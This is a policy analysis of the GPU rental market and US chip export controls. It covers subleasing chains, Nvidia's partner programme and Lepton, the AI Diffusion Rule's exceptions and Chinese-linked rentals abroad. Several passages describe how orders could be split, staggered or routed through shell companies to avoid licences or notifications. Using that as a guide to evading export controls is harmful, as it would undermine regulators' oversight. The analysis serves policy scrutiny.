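Most GPU time is sold at unpublished prices. SemiAnalysis finds that privately negotiated contracts of six months or more make up the bulk of the market. The price of a one-year H100 contract in its survey rose by almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, while AIMultiple's median on-demand price stayed roughly flat over a similar period. According to SemiAnalysis, this is because providers seldom change their on-demand prices and instead sell out when demand rises. By March, on-demand capacity had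 sold out for every type of GPU. Interruptible capacity was also expensive, with customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200.

These wide price differences leave room for middlemen. A reseller with a cheap old lease can add a margin, as can the next firm in the chain, and the tenant may still pay less than a hyperscaler charges.

### An order for 64 GPUs

The order below is invented, but each step follows an arrangement described above. A start-up wants to rent 64 H100s (eight servers) for 90 days. The GPUs' combined TPP is about 1 million, one-twelfth of the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

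The start-up opens an account with a platform that sells GPU time under its own name. The platform has no GPUs available, so it calls a broker. The broker knows a robotics company that leased 64 servers in October 2025 and isn't using all of them. The robotics company sublets eight to the platform, which installs its own software and gives the start-up a login. The owner of the servers keeps them in a landlord's data centre and takes no part in the deal.

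Over 90 days, 64 GPUs provide 138,240 GPU hours. The start-up pays the platform $2.80 per GPU hour, or $387,072. The platform pays the robotics company $2.35, or $324,864, and the robotics company pays the broker 2 per cent of that, about $6,500. The robotics company owes the owner $1.70 per GPU hour, or $235,008, whether or not the GPUs are used, so the owner's invoices are the same with or without the start-up.

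| Party | Start-up's identity | Machines' location | Workload | Source of the start-up's money | Ability to stop the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Unknown | Exact racks | Power draw only | Unknown | Can cut the power |
| Owner | Unknown | Exact racks | Power draw, temperature and perhaps network traffic | Unknown | Can shut servers down remotely |
| Robotics company (leaseholder) | Unknown unless the sublease requires it | Data centre | Little or nothing | Unknown, as the platform pays it | Can end the sublease, or act directly if it has controller access |
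| Broker | Known only if the platform shares it | Usually the city or data centre | Only what the platform tells it | Unknown | None |
| Platform | Account details and the results of any checks | City or data centre | Depends on how much its software records | Card, bank account or crypto wallet | Can suspend the account and stop the software |
| Start-up | Known | Whatever the platform tells it | Known in full | Known | Can stop its own software |

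The platform doesn't pass on the start-up's name, because the robotics company only needs to know that the platform will pay. The server's exact location is also lost between the owner and the start-up. An investigator who starts from a particular server needs records from the owner, the robotics company and the platform to identify the start-up. If any of the three kept no records or refuses to share them, the investigator can't trace the server's use any further.

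The workload is hard for anyone in the chain to see. If a platform passes on bare servers, even the platform may know little more about the workload than the landlord does.

Several parties could switch the machines off, but most couldn't do so selectively. If a government ordered them to cut off the start-up, the landlord and the owner wouldn't know which eight of the 64 servers to stop, because they have never heard of the start-up. They could shut down all 64, but that would also halt the robotics company's work. Only the platform can stop just the start-up's eight servers within minutes.

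The chain would be much shorter on SF Compute's exchange, where one company would have the start-up's account, its payment record and access to the servers' management controllers. But if the start-up were renting the machines out to somebody else, those records would still name the start-up rather than the actual user.

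## Nvidia's partner programmes and DGX Cloud Lepton

Nvidia designs most of the GPUs in these rental chains, so it has some influence over nearly every provider. It runs a partner programme for cloud companies, and in May 2025 it announced DGX Cloud Lepton, a platform for using many providers' GPUs through one account. The programme tests whether a provider's machines work well, but its public terms don't require providers to report who rents them. Lepton could have given Nvidia much more information about tenants, but it seems never to have become the large marketplace that Nvidia described.

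### Who can become a cloud partner

Cloud partners belong to the Nvidia Partner Network, along with server makers, distributors and consultants. Nvidia describes a cloud partner as a company whose main business is selling hosted software and services that use Nvidia products. Nvidia's *Terms and Definitions* defines the term more narrowly, covering only partners that buy Nvidia's hardware design to build a data centre. A reseller with no hardware meets only the first definition.

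Entry-level Registered partners take Nvidia's training and can use its sales and marketing tools. Preferred partners work towards training and revenue targets in return for more benefits, and Elite partners rank above them. How a company joins is less clear. The programme's terms refer to companies registering, but a reply in *How to Become an NPN Partner?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, says companies can't apply and need an invitation.

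Nvidia reserves one status, Reference Platform Cloud Partner, for firms it invites. These partners build on its reference design, a detailed blueprint for a GPU cluster. For GB300 racks, Nvidia's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs* lists designs for power, cooling, servers, network cabling and storage. Nvidia says the blueprint saves partners time and money and ensures that the parts work together.

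Nvidia (2026) sets out the technical standards in its *Requirements for AI Clouds*, last updated in September 2026. They apply mainly to partners that rent GPUs to Nvidia itself, but Nvidia also offers them as a guide for the industry. A set of software tests called AI Cloud Ready covers as many of the requirements as possible. Partners grade themselves on the rest, subject to review. They must also have an auditor's report on their security (SOC 2) and wipe a machine's drives and memory between tenants.

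A separate test, called Exemplar, measures speed. The partner runs Nvidia's benchmarks on each large block of GPUs, such as 512, and must come within 5 per cent of Nvidia's target. A block of 512 GPUs takes up 64 ordinary servers, so a provider with a few dozen servers may be too small to take the test.

Nvidia also helps partners find customers. It publishes a list of partners and lets start-ups in its Inception programme request free credits on the partners' clouds. Nvidia may be the most valuable customer, since a long lease from Nvidia, like one from a hyperscaler, should help a partner borrow. Burch and Margulies (2026) explain in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* that lenders care more about such contracts than about the chips, which lose value quickly.

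### What the terms say about tenants and exports

The Nvidia Partner Network's public terms contain one sentence on legal compliance, which requires partners to comply with all applicable laws and regulations. The terms don't mention export controls or require partners to check who their tenants are. Nvidia can ask a partner's distributor for monthly sales data, but the data covers sales of Nvidia products and wouldn't include a list of tenants.

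Under the technical requirements, a partner's firewall should be able to import lists of internet addresses linked to embargoed places. Blocking Chinese addresses might stop a company's engineer from logging in directly from Shanghai, but it wouldn't stop the company's Singapore office, even though that office also fails the headquarters test.

Nvidia shares some partner documents only with firms it approves, so its private contracts may be stricter. Partners also have to obey export law whatever their contracts say. But a cloud partner's badge is evidence of technical quality, not evidence that the provider has traced its tenants' owners.

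Nvidia asks for far more information when it is the tenant. A partner that rents GPUs to Nvidia must deliver almost all the required logs and measurements within two minutes. The logs include records of network traffic in and out of the cluster. Nvidia can also look up each machine's region, whether it is in use, and the serial numbers or other permanent identifiers of its parts. These requirements do not give Nvidia access to the records of the partner's other tenants, but they suggest that a well-run provider could produce detailed records for a regulator if the law required them.

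### How Lepton connects a developer to a partner's GPUs

*NVIDIA adds marketplace capabilities to DGX Cloud through Lepton acquisition* (Shih, 2025) describes Lepton as a GPU cloud reseller that Nvidia had recently bought. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX Cloud Lepton for GPU Access across Multi-Cloud Platforms* (2025) names ten initial providers for DGX Cloud Lepton, which were to offer tens of thousands of GPUs between them: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Firmus, Foxconn, GMI Cloud, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale, SoftBank and Yotta. In its post announcing early access, Nvidia added Amazon Web Services, Firebird, Fluidstack, Mistral AI, Scaleway and Together AI.

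A start-up that joins Lepton gets a workspace, where its administrator decides who can use which GPUs. The GPUs are divided into node groups, which are sets of machines with the same type of GPU. To train a model, an employee submits a container with the software, chooses a node group and specifies how many GPUs the job needs. Lepton starts the container on free machines and assigns no new work to any that develop faults.

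The start-up still has to get GPUs, and Nvidia's *Node Group* describes two ways to do so. An Nvidia account manager can set up a node group that Lepton manages, or the start-up can use "bring your own compute" to attach machines it already owns or rents. Nvidia's *Add Machines* explains that the administrator attaches them by either giving Lepton remote access or running a command on each one.

ABI Research's *NVIDIA GTC in Paris Brings a Boost to the Burgeoning European Neocloud* describes Lepton at launch as a free service for managing machines that customers owned or had already rented, with on-demand access to GPUs still planned. A start-up using rented machines would have signed a contract with the provider before using Lepton, and would have kept paying that provider.

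Billing for managed machines probably worked differently. Nvidia's (2025) general agreement for its cloud services lets customers buy through an authorised reseller, which sets the price and collects payment. They can also buy through an approved cloud marketplace, or directly from Nvidia if it expressly agrees. In each case the customer also accepts Nvidia's own terms, although service-specific terms can override the general ones.

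Lepton gives Nvidia much more information than the partner programme does. It records each user's requests, every job's logs, and GPU utilisation and temperature. The cloud agreement allows Nvidia to collect logs, usage data and details of installed applications to run and improve its services. Nvidia can also investigate misuse and report it to the authorities. But it promises to use customers' own files only to provide the service, so it might see that a company had kept 512 GPUs busy for three weeks without knowing what model the company was training.

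The agreement also bans resale without Nvidia's permission and normally limits access to the customer's own staff and contractors. These terms would close the gap left by subletting if customers obeyed them, but a customer that resold access anyway would still appear in Nvidia's records under its own name.

| Arrangement | Who the tenant pays | What Nvidia can see | What Nvidia can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
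| Partner rents GPUs to the tenant directly | The partner or its reseller | Hardware sales, but normally not tenants | The partner's membership and future supplies |
| Lepton with the tenant's own or rented machines | The provider, if the machines are rented | The Lepton account, jobs and machine health | The Lepton account, but not the machines |
| Lepton with managed machines | A reseller, a cloud marketplace or Nvidia | The Lepton account, jobs and machine health | The account and access to the GPUs |
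| Nvidia rents GPUs from a partner for its own work | Nvidia is the tenant | Detailed logs of its own cluster | Its own jobs |

Nvidia has the least control over tenants that bring their own machines. A suspended tenant would lose some convenient software but could still log in to the same GPUs directly and keep using them.

### What happened to Lepton and DGX Cloud

Before Lepton, Nvidia launched DGX Cloud to let companies rent computing power directly from it. The Decoder reports that Nvidia committed about $13 billion to renting its own chips back from Amazon and other large clouds, and resold some of the capacity to customers such as the drug company Amgen. Insiders said demand was low, partly because DGX Cloud cost more than ordinary clouds. Nvidia denied changing its strategy, and Nvidia executive Alexis Black Bjorlin said the service was fully booked.

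Gardizy and Ma reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had reorganised its cloud division and given up competing with Amazon's cloud (*Nvidia Restructures Cloud Team After Retreating From AWS Competition*). According to Tom's Hardware, DGX Cloud moved into Nvidia's main engineering organisation to focus on internal research (*Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort to make its own public cloud*). TechRadar likewise says DGX Cloud would mainly serve Nvidia's own needs (*Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition*).

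Nvidia's publications since then fit those reports. In its September 2026 requirements, Nvidia treats DGX Cloud as a buyer of partners' capacity, and a November post on its *DGX Cloud* blog is about restarting interrupted training runs. DGX Cloud still exists, but it now looks more like a customer renting capacity under very strict requirements than a cloud company.

Lepton's current status is harder to establish. On 8 January 2026 Nvidia edited its launch post to remove the details of the early-access programme. Lepton's product page was still online in July, but its suggested next steps linked to other Nvidia products instead of a sign-up form. The documentation, including Nvidia's *Introduction*, was still online in September. Nvidia doesn't appear to have announced a closure, so Lepton may survive as management software for existing customers, but there is little sign that it ever became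 a large marketplace.

### Whether an aggregator could restore a single point of control

In the hypothetical order for 64 GPUs, an investigator needed records from three firms to trace a server to the start-up. If the owner had listed its machines on a single platform that also ran the jobs, the platform's operator alone could have identified the start-up, shown which servers it used and when, and stopped its jobs without disrupting other customers' jobs.

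Unlike ordinary brokers, Nvidia could also penalise a partner by refusing to supply it with the next generation of chips. Its partner terms already let it end a company's membership at any time, for any reason.

But an aggregator can only control the capacity that passes through it. Lepton offered "tens of thousands" of GPUs at launch. Even 100,000 H100s would be only half a per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. CoreWeave alone owned more than eight times that amount, so it must have rented out or reserved nearly all of its capacity outside Lepton.

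Neoclouds have their own sales channels. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) reports that Nebius and Vultr are recruiting outside firms to sell their GPU services. An executive at one such firm, World Wide Technology, gave the example of a customer renting 1,000 B300s for a year for about $45 million, of which his company might keep 5 per cent. The neocloud and the reseller would both have records of that deal, but an Nvidia platform wouldn't. Such a platform is even less likely to cover gaming PCs rented through marketplaces such as Salad.

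Nvidia could try to force partners to rent out all their GPUs through Lepton, but that would put it between cloud companies and their tenants. Those companies, which include Nvidia's largest customers, would have good reason to resist. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's retreat from the public cloud eased friction with them.

The strength of the threat to withhold chips also depends on how scarce they are. In 2025 buyers could wait more than six months for GPUs. By June 2026, according to Burch and Margulies, a newcomer could order B300 servers from a reseller or server maker with a deposit of 10 to 20 per cent and get them in 8 to 16 weeks. They write that "NVIDIA and Dell will sell to anyone". Margulies runs a compute company and has an interest in encouraging newcomers. But if the description is right, a provider that Nvidia blacklisted could probably find another firm to buy servers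 for it.

The shortage that Nanos and colleagues described three months later doesn't contradict this, because a cloud can have no spare GPUs to rent out while new servers are still on sale to anyone with space and power for them. A shortage of new chips would give Nvidia more leverage. The second-hand market also gives it leverage, because owners were so reluctant to sell old GPUs that Burch and Margulies found a new B300 easier to buy than a used H100. But withholding future chips doesn't affect those a provider has already installed.

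Nvidia's financial support for neoclouds may be a better source of leverage. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls the company "something of a central bank" for them. In October 2026, *Huang* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia was also in talks to back Firmus, one of Lepton's original providers, after Firmus's stock-market listing failed. Some of Nvidia's support takes the form of debt backstops, promises to step in if a borrower can't pay. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes them as a way to broaden access to compute.

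Nvidia could make tenant checks a condition of a backstop. A neocloud may be able to buy servers from several resellers, but it would find a guarantor of Nvidia's size much harder to replace, especially since newcomers already pay interest of 11 per cent or more. But backstops could also remove an existing check. Lenders normally assess the finances of a neocloud's main tenant rather than those of the neocloud itself, so they have to find out who the tenant is. They have less reason to do so if Nvidia guarantees the debt.

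### Responsibility for end users

Nvidia's contracts place responsibility for end users on its partners and customers. Under the partner terms, partners must provide all support to end users. The terms also exclude Nvidia's liability for damages arising from a partner's relationship with those users and cap its total liability under the agreement at $10,000. If somebody sues Nvidia over a partner's sales, the partner must defend Nvidia and cover the claim.

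The cloud agreement takes a similar approach to exports. Customers promise to follow US export rules and not to provide service to embargoed countries or to military users covered by US trade rules. Nvidia reserves the right to investigate and suspend customers, but doesn't promise to check who they are. Its software for locating chips wouldn't identify them either, because a restricted company can remotely use a GPU that is in a permitted location.

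Nvidia has reason to care about violations because it needs export licences and the US government's goodwill. But it also earns more when its partners buy more chips, and sometimes when they rent out more of them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* reports that some agreements give Nvidia a share of revenue above a threshold.

Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed $1 billion of a neocloud's debt, and a tenant that pays a fifth of the neocloud's rent turns out to have a Chinese parent. Dropping the tenant would protect Nvidia's standing in Washington, but it could also leave the neocloud unable to repay its loans, and the lenders would claim the money from Nvidia. Even without a guarantee, Nvidia could lose a lot of sales by scrutinising a big buyer too closely. One big buyer was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US officials have investigated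 over possible Chinese access to its chips.

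## How the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated small overseas providers

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have involved the US government in most overseas purchases of advanced AI chips, including those by small GPU clouds. BIS never enforced the rule's new licence requirements, but the rule shows how a system might set different terms for small, medium-sized and large owners of chips.

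### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, but made it easy to get or unnecessary for favoured buyers. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) compares the resulting three groups of countries to first class, coach and no ticket.

The favoured group was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The most restricted group was Macau and the Country Group D:5 states, including China, whose applications BIS would normally refuse. Every other country was in the middle group. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* notes that the rule extended chip controls to dozens of countries for the first time, including India, Malaysia and Poland.

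The rule extended the headquarters test to all three groups, so a Malaysian-owned cloud in Amsterdam didn't qualify for the terms available to a Dutch one.

Each middle-group country had a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would refuse further licences once a country had used up its allocation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a government could double its country's allocation by giving the US government certain assurances.

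### The routes open to a buyer

A provider in the middle group could apply for an ordinary licence. According to the rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the application had to include a purchase order and the total TPP of the chips. BIS would normally approve it while the country's allocation lasted. The licence would cover only the quantity in the purchase order and would usually expire after a year.

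Larger companies could instead become validated end users. BIS approved the company once, and suppliers could then ship to it without a licence for each order. Only companies from the allied group could get universal status, which let them build data centres in any country outside D:5 and Macau. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in allied countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. National status was also open to companies from the middle group, but it covered only one country at a time, and each company had a ceiling that rose every quarter until 2027.

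Both kinds of status came with demanding security requirements. The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, a strict US government standard for cloud security, and an accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed round-the-clock guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The company had to vet its staff, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, and report its chip holdings twice a year. A company with national status also had to give BIS a list of its customers.

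A small buyer could avoid all of this through the Low Processing Performance exception. Suppliers could send each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence (BIS, *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, 2025), which is about 1,700 H100s. These chips didn't count towards the national allocation (CSIS, *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*).

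Because BIS set the limits in TPP, they allowed far fewer of the newer chips:

| Limit or reporting threshold | Million TPP | H100s | GPUs in GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier must notify BIS before a shipment under the small-buyer exception | 3.2 | 200 | 50 |
| Small-buyer exception, per recipient per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 450 |
| Allied buyer's certificate must go to BIS | 253 | 16,000 | 4,200 |
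| National status, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 10,600 |
| National allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| National status, per company per country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 84,400 |

### A 500-GPU provider in Malaysia

A Malaysian company with no foreign parent could have bought 500 H100s to rent out without a licence, because they come to 7.9 million TPP, less than a third of the annual limit. It could have placed two more orders of the same size that year.

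The company would have had to sign a short certificate promising not to pass the chips to a prohibited user or use, and confirming that it had not already received its full allowance that year. The certificate had no questions about tenants or security. The promise about prohibited users probably covered little of the rental business either, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley describes that position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

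The sale would not have needed US government approval. The supplier would have had to send BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days of shipping the chips. It would also have had to notify BIS before shipping all 500 GPUs together, but three deliveries of about 170 would each have fallen below the threshold for advance notice. If the supplier split the order this way, BIS would have learned of the sale only from the certificate, possibly after the chips had arrived.

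A small cloud could have failed to qualify for the exception because of how it bought its GPUs or which ones it chose. According to an official notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, the exception didn't cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country. A provider that bought its servers from a local dealer would therefore have needed a licence, and its 500 GPUs would have counted towards Malaysia's allocation. Five hundred GPUs in GB300 racks come to 30 million TPP, which is over the annual limit, so a provider could also have needed a licence because it wanted newer hardware.

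### A 5,000-GPU provider in Malaysia

A Malaysian provider that wanted 5,000 H100s would have needed 79 million TPP, almost three times the exception's annual limit. It might still have avoided a licence by spreading deliveries over three calendar years, because the limit reset each January and nothing in the exception's text prohibited splitting an order this way. The company could have received 1,699 GPUs in December 2025, another 1,699 during 2026 and the last 1,602 in January 2027.

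To get all 5,000 GPUs at once, the provider would need a licence, and BIS would review the order before the supplier shipped any chips. The order would use a tenth of Malaysia's allocation, or 38 per cent if the 5,000 GPUs were in GB300 racks. The rule didn't attach standard security or tenant checks to ordinary licences, but BIS could add conditions to any licence it granted.

If other buyers had already used up the allocation, the provider could have applied for national validated end-user status. By the end of 2025, that would have let it hold about 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, twenty times as many as it wanted. But it would have had to promise to meet all the security requirements, and Malaysia's government might have had to reach an agreement with the US government first. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), another official notice, describes an "intensive application process" with review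 by several agencies.

This provider would have faced many more checks than its smaller neighbour. It would have had to tell BIS who its current and potential customers were when it applied, and send a new customer list every six months. BIS could have inspected its records on site, and the outside assessor would have examined its security every year. The company would also have had to show that it could prove its chips were still in Malaysia, for example by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby.

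Some of these costs, such as the guards and the annual assessment, aren't much lower for a smaller data centre. A company with 100,000 GPUs could spread them over twenty times as much revenue. This left mid-sized providers in the most awkward position, because they were too big for the exception and too small to afford validated status easily.

### A provider in an allied state with foreign tenants

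A Dutch provider with no parent outside the allied group could have bought 5,000 or 50,000 H100s without a licence. It would have used a separate exception for allied buyers, set out in *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The provider would have signed one certificate for all its future purchases. The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only if the provider was receiving 253 million TPP, so a small provider's certificate would have stayed in the supplier's files.

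This certificate did mention tenants. The provider promised not to rent out the chips for training certain frontier models if the tenant or its ultimate parent was from outside the allied group, unless BIS agreed. According to Mince's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the main test for those models was whether training used at least 10^26 operations and the developer had not published the weights. The promise didn't stop a Brazilian or Chinese company from renting the Dutch GPUs to run an existing model or train a smaller one. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) likewise warned of a "big loophole" in the rule's limits on Chinese access to cloud computing.

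To keep the promise, the provider would have had to know who owned each tenant and roughly how much computation the tenant was putting into one model. The amount of computation is hard to establish when the tenant uses several clouds. If a tenant rented 1,000 H100s from each of five Dutch providers, the 5,000 GPUs would need at least 117 days to perform 10^26 operations, even at their full 8-bit datasheet speed, and each provider would see only a fifth of that work. The exception didn't require providers to report their tenants to anyone, so in practice each provider would have been checking its own compliance.

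### Why the owner had to apply

In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said that when several companies shared the running of a data centre, the owner of the chips should apply for validated status. The owner had to name the other companies involved if it couldn't vouch for everything itself, and BIS could ask those companies for written assurances. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed its own validated status.

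For validated data centres, the rule would have exposed part of the rental chain. On an exchange like SF Compute's, where investors can own servers that the exchange controls, both the investors and the exchange might have needed approval. A reseller with no control over the machines would have appeared on the owner's customer list, but the list would not have had to include the reseller's own customers.

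The small-buyer exception gave BIS much less information. It defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, and the certificate didn't have to identify who would operate them. An owner could buy 1,000 GPUs and lease them all to a reseller without telling BIS about the reseller. The reseller didn't have to apply for anything, because it wasn't buying chips.

Marketplaces would have fallen outside the system in a similar way. On Vast.ai, the limits would have applied to each host separately. Ten unrelated hosts in Malaysia could together have bought almost 17,000 H100s in a year under the exception and listed them all on one platform. Neither the platform nor the hosts would have had to report that total. Hosts with gaming cards would have faced even fewer requirements, since AGORA's text of the rule includes another exception for chips not designed or marketed for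 data centres.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, noted in its comments on the rule that chip companies had no control over customers who used computing power without possessing the hardware.

### A small-buyer exception or an advantage for hyperscalers?

BIS had a reasonable argument for exempting small buyers from licensing. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* justified the exception by saying that the quantities were well below those needed to train the most advanced models. At their full 8-bit datasheet speed, 1,700 H100s would take almost a year to perform 10^26 operations, and real training runs are considerably slower. Requiring a licence for every university or start-up would have taken BIS a lot of time and provided little information about frontier training.

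This argument is stronger for a single buyer than for a group acting together. The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so a company couldn't multiply its allowance by opening subsidiaries. But it could have arranged for shell companies with different owners on paper to buy the chips. Thirty such companies could have received about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than Malaysia's three-year allocation, and none of those chips would have counted towards that allocation.

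The scheme would have been expensive and hard to hide at that scale. At Patel and Nishball's price of $270,000 per server, each company would have spent about $57 million. The association says manufacturers usually know the end user because they have to discuss the purpose, networking and power supply of such a system. A smaller scheme, with a few companies buying several hundred GPUs each, would have been easier to disguise. BIS would have had the companies' names from the certificates, but somebody would have had to investigate who was behind the companies. The association doubted that BIS had enough staff to enforce the rule.

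Officials considered lowering the limit in 2025. InnovationAus' *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* quotes a source who said the new administration might cut it from about 1,700 H100s to 500. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* reports that former officials had suggested either a similar cut, so that the government could see more shipments, or stronger KYC rules. A limit of 500 would have put the 500-GPU provider in Malaysia right at the threshold. A shell-company scheme would have needed more than three times as many companies to buy the same number of chips, but honest small clouds would have needed licences more often.

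The industry objected that the limits were already too tight. Some of the association's members had seen the TPP of their products rise almost fourfold in two years, and expected it to keep doubling or tripling. The jump from the H100 to the GPUs in GB300 racks is about that size. A fixed limit would therefore have allowed fewer and fewer chips unless BIS kept raising it.

The association also criticised the national allocations, noting that India and Luxembourg would get the same amount. It predicted that buyers would rush to apply early to secure their share or shut out competitors, and warned that a single hyperscaler could use up a country's whole allocation. That danger was probably smaller than it sounds, because chips bought under validated status didn't count towards the allocation, and the hyperscalers had the most to gain from that status.

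But validated status would have given them an even bigger advantage. With universal status, Google could have installed up to 7 per cent of its compute in Malaysia. Epoch AI credits Google with 5 million H100-equivalents, so its limit would have been 350,000, about seven times as much as all ordinary licence holders there combined. The association warned of a "global oligopoly" at the expense of smaller US clouds. SemiAnalysis similarly judged that the rule favoured Google, Microsoft and Amazon over neoclouds from the middle group of countries.

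A Malaysian company with national status could eventually have held 320,000 H100s in Malaysia, not far short of Google's figure, so the rule formally left room for a large local competitor. But a 5,000-GPU firm would have struggled because it had to pay for FedRAMP-level security, and perhaps wait for a diplomatic agreement, before it had a large firm's revenue.

### Withdrawal before enforcement

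Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possible replacements, including a stricter worldwide licensing system without country groups, an end to the exceptions for small orders, and controls aimed at smuggling centres in Southeast Asia.

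The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule took eighteen months. A draft went to other agencies for review in late February 2026 and then disappeared from the government's tracking system, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the old system, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

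Meanwhile the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and BIS had not submitted the order.

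BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced its new controls on remote access. Morrison Foerster reports that the document deleted several licence exceptions and the controls on model weights, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the rule's worldwide reach over foreign-made chips. The national allocations never limited anyone's purchases, so there is no evidence on whether hyperscalers would have crowded out small clouds, or on how many shell companies would have applied for 1,700 GPUs each.

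## Chinese-linked customers renting restricted chips abroad

Because the US did not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian or Indonesian company with no Chinese parent could buy tens of thousands of advanced chips without a US licence and rent them to Chinese customers. Several providers reportedly did so. Investigators suspect other companies in the region of sending the chips on to China, which is more serious.

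### Rental, subsidiary purchase and smuggling

News reports often run together three ways for a Chinese company to get the use of restricted chips.

The simplest way for a Chinese company to use restricted chips is to rent them abroad. A foreign company buys the chips, keeps them in a third country and lets the Chinese company log in. This was generally legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't treat remote computing as an export. BIS changed its approach with the remote-access rule that appears in its *News and Updates* for 16 November 2026.

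A Chinese company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary and keep them abroad. The headquarters test has required a licence for such sales since November 2023. Smuggling means shipping the chips into China without a licence, usually by giving a false destination.

| Route | Where the chips end up | Who owns them | US law before November 2026 | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
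| Rental | A third country | A foreign provider | Generally legal without a licence | The rental contract or account records |
| Subsidiary purchase | A third country | A company with a Chinese parent | Illegal without a licence | Ownership records up to the ultimate parent |
| Smuggling | China | Whoever receives them | Illegal without a licence | Shipping records, or serial numbers found in China |

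One company can be involved in all three. If a provider has a hidden Chinese parent, its purchases are illegal even if it rents out every chip from a data centre in Singapore. An inspector who finds all the chips in their racks can rule out smuggling, but does not learn who owns the provider.

### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell these routes apart. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, a spin-off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that US officials have been investigating its ownership and whether it smuggled Nvidia chips into China.

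The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. At Patel and Nishball's price of $270,000 per server, that would pay for about 7,400 servers containing 59,000 H100s, though the real number depends on which chips Megaspeed bought and how much it spent on networking. 59,000 H100s come to about 940 million TPP, more than the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to Malaysia for three years.

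Suspicion grew because Megaspeed appeared to have imported more hardware than its known data centres could hold. The sites' power capacity gives a rough check. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 7,400 of them would need about 74 megawatts before cooling. If the known sites have much less power than that, some of the servers must be elsewhere or switched off.

Chips that were somewhere else were not necessarily in China. Megaspeed could have had servers in a warehouse, leased space that reporters didn't know about, or resold equipment to a legitimate buyer. Chips can also sit unused while waiting for power, as some of CoreWeave's have. The gap was a good reason to count the chips in person, but it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them.

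Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) also reports the company's internal investigation. The census could be strong evidence if the lawyers matched serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records and someone independent of the company checked the results, but a total supplied by Megaspeed would be much weaker evidence.

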